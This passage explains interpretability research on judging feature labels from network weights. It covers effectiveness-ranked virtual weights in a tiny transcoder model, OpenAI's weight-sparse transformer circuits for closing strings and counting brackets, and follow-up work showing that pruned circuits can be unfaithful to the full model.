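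The model was small enough to measure how individual weights affect the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Another advantage is that tokens need no labels. If the weight between an input token and an output token makes no sense, a badly extracted feature can't be the reason.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

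effectiveness = ½ × E[Varₚ(a)]

Here, a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits on a given token, p is the model's list of output probabilities, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by p. Variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities, and a list of identical amounts has a variance of zero. The average covers about 537 million tokens of training text. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is measured here in nats, the same unit as the loss.

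For a weight w that affects only one logit, j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source (1 if a token is present and 0 if it is not, for example). A large weight can therefore have very little effect if token j is almost never plausible when the source is active.

A weight's helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. The weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

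Suppose two weights act after the token "IN". A weight of 3 promotes "utions", which still has a probability of only 0.00001, and a weight of 1 promotes "E", which has a probability of 0.2. Each occurrence of "IN" adds ½ × 9 × 0.00001 = 0.000045 to the first weight's effectiveness score and ½ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the second's. The smaller weight is about 1,800 times as effective.

Removing the weight to "E" raises the loss by 0.86 when "E" is the correct next token and lowers it by 0.14 when it isn't. If "E" follows "IN" one time in five, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.06 on average, so the weight is helpful. If "utions" never follows "IN", removing the weight to "utions" always lowers the loss, though only by about 0.00001 in this example.

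The weight to "E" also shows why it can take a huge amount of text to tell whether a weight is helpful or harmful. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and the average effect is usually close to zero. Turner and colleagues used the whole training set for the connections in their worked examples, and a billion tokens for each random sample of weights.

### Three lists of output tokens

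The numbers above are invented, but the tokens come from the first worked example. After reading ACETYLCHOLINE as far as "IN", the model has to predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top results, and "T" and "E" ranked first and second. The other top tokens were also upper-case continuations that could plausibly follow "IN". An analyst would therefore get a sensible description of what "IN" promotes from the effective weights, but a misleading one from the largest weights.

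Large weights were sometimes informative, as with one feature that fires on Chinese text. The model's vocabulary is too small to include most Chinese characters, so the model writes them in several pieces. The feature's largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the pieces that begin many characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". These large weights were helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness hardly changed the list. The raw output-token projection therefore correctly supported the label "Chinese text".

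A third feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest output weights were to tokens in Arabic script. Those connections were ineffective or harmful, and they moved down the list when the researchers sorted it by effectiveness. An analyst who looked only at the weights might see a serious conflict with the label and conclude that the feature has a second meaning or marks a switch between languages.

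Even after sorting, some of the feature's most harmful weights remained near the top of the list, mixed in with helpful ones, because they were also quite effective. These weights make the model's predictions worse, but they do change its output, so they belong in an accurate description of what the feature does. Effectiveness can therefore matter more than helpfulness for checking a label, though helpfulness becomes important when the label is meant to describe what the feature contributes to the model's performance.

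### A newline feature with the wrong inputs

In the fourth example, the conflict came from a missing path. Feature 1254 fires strongly only on newline tokens and weakly on some other whitespace, such as indentation spaces. Its 50 strongest activations were all in blocks of repeated declarations, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. It promotes newlines and other whitespace. "Newlines in lists of declarations" seems a good label.

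The weights from the current token appear to contradict the label. The newline token has only a weak positive weight to the feature, similar in size to many others. Other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights, although the feature sometimes fires on them. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which might suggest that the feature responds to a token's position rather than its identity.

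Turner and colleagues first ruled out position as the cause of the feature firing. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, but these two inputs almost cancel. Across 271 text samples, when one rose by 1, the other fell by about 1. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of the input required for the feature to fire.

The remaining input arrives through attention, from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace both attend to these tokens and receive similar input from them. Suppose, as a simplification, that the feature fires when its total input is at least 5, and that attention supplies 6 in a list of declarations. A newline adds 0.2, for a total of 6.2, so the feature fires. A space adds −3, for a total of 3, so it doesn't. The feature would fire on a space only if attention supplied at least 8, which may happen occasionally.

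The negative weights therefore support the label. Attention detects the surrounding code, and the weights from whitespace stop the feature from firing on most tokens that aren't newlines. The newline doesn't need a large positive weight because it only has to avoid blocking the input from attention.

WeightLens, ERA and TWERA would all miss this explanation because they leave out input from attention. An attribution graph for a prompt containing such code would include the input from "public".

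Ranking by effectiveness put the relevant weights at the top of the list because, for connections into a feature, Turner and colleagues calculate whether the feature would have fired without the weight. A negative weight counts as effective if removing it would switch the feature on. ERA would score that weight zero wherever the feature is off.

### Removing ineffective weights

The four examples don't show how common interference is across the whole model. To find out, Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had kept out of training.

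| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 0.070 nats |

An increase of 0.011 nats in the loss means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average, and an increase of 0.070 nats means it falls by about 7%. Removing weights by size did much worse than removing them by effectiveness. It raised the loss more at every level of pruning, both overall and within almost every group of weights tested separately.

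In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss. Within each of the six kinds of weight, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. An analyst can therefore be more confident that a very effective connection helps the model, but she can't tell from the score alone whether a moderately effective one does.

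The researchers could remove most of the weights, but too many remained to read. Removing 85% left about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When they kept only 1%, roughly the original model's parameter count, the model performed much worse.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and roughly 40% were harmful on average. Many of these averages were too close to zero to be certain of their sign, but counting only the clear cases still left a large share of the weights helpful. Measuring helpfulness directly therefore didn't suggest that the model could be much smaller.

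Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. The smaller set would contain about eight million weights, which might be manageable if most of them were easy to interpret. But these estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone won't produce a model that people can read, and they doubt a better score would help much. They suspect tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. If the model handles tokens in groups, such as languages or parts of speech, a few connections between groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. Another approach is to limit connections during training, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), where most of a model's weights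 are zero.

All the measurements of harm come from this one tiny model, and Turner and colleagues know of no earlier work that used the effect on the loss to demonstrate an interference weight in a trained transformer. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and several of the transcoder's features have mixed meanings. A larger model has more dimensions but also many more features, so the proportion of harmful weights could be higher or lower. The researchers chose the worked examples to illustrate particular points, and they didn't report what an analyst would most like to know, which is how often a feature's largest weights are misleading.

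### Before using a connection as evidence

An analyst who finds a large virtual weight should first find out whether the model uses it. For a positive weight, she should find text on which both features fire and check whether the connection contributes significantly to the downstream feature's activation. For a negative weight, she also needs text on which the upstream feature fires and the downstream one does not, so that she can calculate whether the downstream feature would have fired without the connection.

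Connections to output tokens are easier to check because the effectiveness of a feature's weight to a token depends only on the weight, the feature's activations and the token's probability. One pass through a body of text can therefore score every token. Turner and colleagues think this could be useful in other models, although calculating effectiveness for most other kinds of connection takes too much computation in the largest models. If a feature labelled "French word endings" mainly promotes Arabic tokens in its raw projection, a researcher should sort the tokens by effectiveness before changing the label.

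A researcher also has to account for the feature's other inputs before concluding that a strange connection conflicts with the label. For the newline feature, that meant adding the input from attention and from positions. A single weight with an unexpected sign is weak evidence against a label. The evidence is much stronger if the total input makes the feature fire on text that doesn't fit the label.

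The text she uses for these tests limits what she can conclude. A connection from seating plans to the supposed chess feature might have no effect in a million game records but activate the feature on a theatre ticket. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If the label only has to describe what the feature does on ordinary text, she can ignore a connection that has no effect there, but she has to test it if she needs to predict how the feature will respond to unusual or adversarial inputs.

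## Language models trained to have few connections

After Turner and colleagues removed 85% of the virtual weights in their tiny model, about 50 million remained, far too many to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so an analyst can list them all rather than only the largest. These connections are also part of the model itself, while connections between transcoder features are part of a replacement model.

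### Training and pruning

The researchers trained models resembling GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The only dense part is a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens.

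The team then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit is a set of nodes and the nonzero weights between them. A node can be a neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream (a residual channel). The algorithm fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation, a method called mean ablation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

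At any given task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuits perform their tasks with the rest of the network fixed, but this is weak evidence that the model uses them, because the algorithm searched for that property. The team therefore also ablated only the circuit. This made performance on the tasks much worse, though the paper shows it only as a graph.

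### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark, and an attention head in layer 10 carries the information to the end of the string.

| Unit | What feeds it | What it feeds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 863 | The opening token, through channel 207 | Channels 985 and 460 | Double quote detector |
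| Neuron 2790 | The opening token, through channel 205 | Channels 985 and 460 | Single quote detector |
| Channel 985 | Both neurons; positive for either kind of quote | The head's key | Quote detector |
| Channel 460 | Both neurons; positive for double quotes, negative for single | The head's value | Quote type classifier |
| Channel 83 | The head's output | The choice of closing quote | How the string began |

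Channels 985 and 460 are both positive on a double quotation mark, so their activating examples could look similar, but their connections differ. Channel 985 feeds the key, which helps determine where the head attends, while channel 460 feeds the value, which determines what information the head carries. An analyst who looked only at channel 460's highest activations might label it "double quotes" and miss that its negative values represent single quotes.

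Suppose channel 985 is 1 on any opening quote and 0 elsewhere, and channel 460 is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one. At the end of the string, the head attends mainly to the opening quote because of channel 985. It then copies the 1 or −1 from channel 460 to channel 83, and the sign determines the closing quote. Attribution graphs with frozen attention would leave out channel 985's role.

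The explanation also assumes that the head's query is constant. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a fixed value and measured the loss on all kinds of code. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so the constant reproduces most of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could give these units further functions. When the team examined the nodes on ordinary code, only some kept exactly the same meaning. Channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but the researchers chose it as an especially clear example.

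### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". The token "[" writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 adds them into a value that is high at every opening bracket. The head writes its result to channel 1249, which the team labelled "nesting depth". A head in layer 4 uses this channel as its query. This second head has a strong attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention, so its output, which promotes "]]", is large only when channel 1249 is high enough.

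Channel 1249 measures the proportion of tokens so far that are opening brackets, which is a different quantity from nesting depth. The layer 2 head has a query close to zero and constant keys, so it attends equally to all the tokens so far and returns an average. The label "nesting depth" fits the channel's activations on short lists because they are higher when the list is nested.

The table uses invented numbers to show when the difference matters. It assumes that the model writes "]]" when the proportion is above 0.15.

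| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Proportion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |

The real model makes both errors. When the team put a comment with an unmatched bracket above a flat list, the model incorrectly closed the list with "]]". On long nested lists, it gave "]" a higher probability than the correct "]]", and this effect tracked the fall in channel 1249's activation. The long-list test used the full model, so the prediction did not depend on pruning. The paper gives no success rate for the misleading comments.

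The channel's connections showed that "nesting depth" was the wrong label, and the model's behaviour confirmed this. The channel becomes weaker as a list grows longer, which would not happen if it tracked true nesting depth. "Proportion of opening brackets" predicts more of what the model does, although the researchers still use "nesting depth" in their diagrams.

The bracket circuit is harder to read in full than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified account also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. They were optimistic that someone could find the string circuit without knowing the task, but thought the bracket circuit would be difficult to find that way. They chose the circuits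 they examined for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each.

### Readable circuits that may not be the model's own

Pruning can also produce a convincing circuit that works differently from the full model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran four checks on whether they worked the same way as the full models.

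In the first check, he pruned a model for a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed only about ten nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But the method had still found a small circuit for something the model had no reason to compute.

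He also found a circuit in which a head attended equally to all tokens, although the same head attended strongly to the name in the original model. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were active almost only on names. From this circuit alone, an analyst would have missed how the original model finds the name.

The third check is the most relevant to labels. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements and suppressed the question mark. In the original model, the node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node was negative on female names after pruning but positive on male names before. Pruning changes the inputs that reach a node, so the node can take on a role it didn't have in the original model. A label based on the node's activations in the pruned circuit would then match a label based on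 its neighbours there, but both would be wrong about the original model.

Drori also tested how the circuits generalise. In "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun should match Rita. He pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of Alex's gender. The original model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

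Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says his results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. One important difference from OpenAI's setup is that he set the removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. In a reply to his post, someone apparently from the OpenAI team praised the evidence that nodes change roles, but reported that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in the team's own experiments.

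Another reply suggested a stricter test, because an algorithm that removes many nodes at once can choose ones whose effects cancel out. After the algorithm has chosen which nodes to keep, an adversary could choose which of the others to ablate to make the loss as high as possible, and a faithful circuit should still work.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness. Drori didn't examine the string or bracket circuits. The label for channel 1249 seems fairly safe from his objection because the label predicted errors in the unpruned model. Before relying on a label for another unit, an analyst should compare the unit's activations with and without pruning.

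### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the full model instead of pruning it, and recorded where each removal changed the next-token predictions most. A language model read those places, with up to eight tokens on either side, and wrote 100 short Python functions to identify them. One weight in OpenAI's code model, for example, affects predictions on the words "import" and "from".

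To test a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function returned "true", then only where it returned "false". Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it at the "true" positions reduces the increase to 0.0001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it at the "false" positions recovers only 10%, the function has identified almost all the places where the weight matters. The score is the lower of the first fraction and one minus the second, which here is 0.9. A description had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. A function that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

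The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights with a successful description. In the strictest test, a description's average score over ten new text samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
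| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description, but this range doesn't match any column of the results. The strictest test supports 10 to 15% for the sparse models. Results differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may arise because dense models are harder to measure, since removing one weight from them rarely changes the loss much.

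A successful description identifies when a weight matters, but not what it does. The functions also can't easily express meaning or long-range context, so some weights without a successful description may still have a simple role. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same token can appear inside or outside a string. Letting the function look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

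Descriptions of weights can add detail to a neuron's label. In Drori's sparse model, neuron 2461 fires on verbs such as "said" and "whispered", so it could be labelled "speech verbs". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects, since the others had too little effect to measure. Six activate the neuron on speech verbs, three suppress it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and one suppresses it on "would" and "could". Seven others respond to punctuation, and three have narrower roles. Inhibition therefore helps the neuron distinguish speech from thought, which a list of activating examples would not show. Some of these descriptions are tentative. The one for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of the weight's effect and failed the test.

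### The cost of sparsity and attempts on ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way.

Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing its total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as a challenge. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

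The OpenAI team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's quote type classifier from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that a label from the sparse model can apply to the dense one, but they cover only two small examples.

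In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori instead left the original model unchanged and limited the connections in a replacement model. He trained transcoders and SAEs for Pythia-70m together with a mask that permanently removes most of the virtual weights between their features. The mask should remove interference weights while keeping useful inhibitory ones, which methods based on features firing together tend to miss. The replacement still takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain where heads attend.

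Many of the remaining connections made sense. A feature for biographies, especially passages about education, received input from a similar feature, which received input from features for words like "university". But a feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 upstream connections, mostly to features that fired on "of" in different contexts. One general feature would have been enough for these. One of the strongest inputs fired specifically on "of the", which doesn't fit the label. Many features never fired, and reconstruction was poor. Drori doubted that these connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, and expected obvious gains only for features with fewer than about 20 connections.
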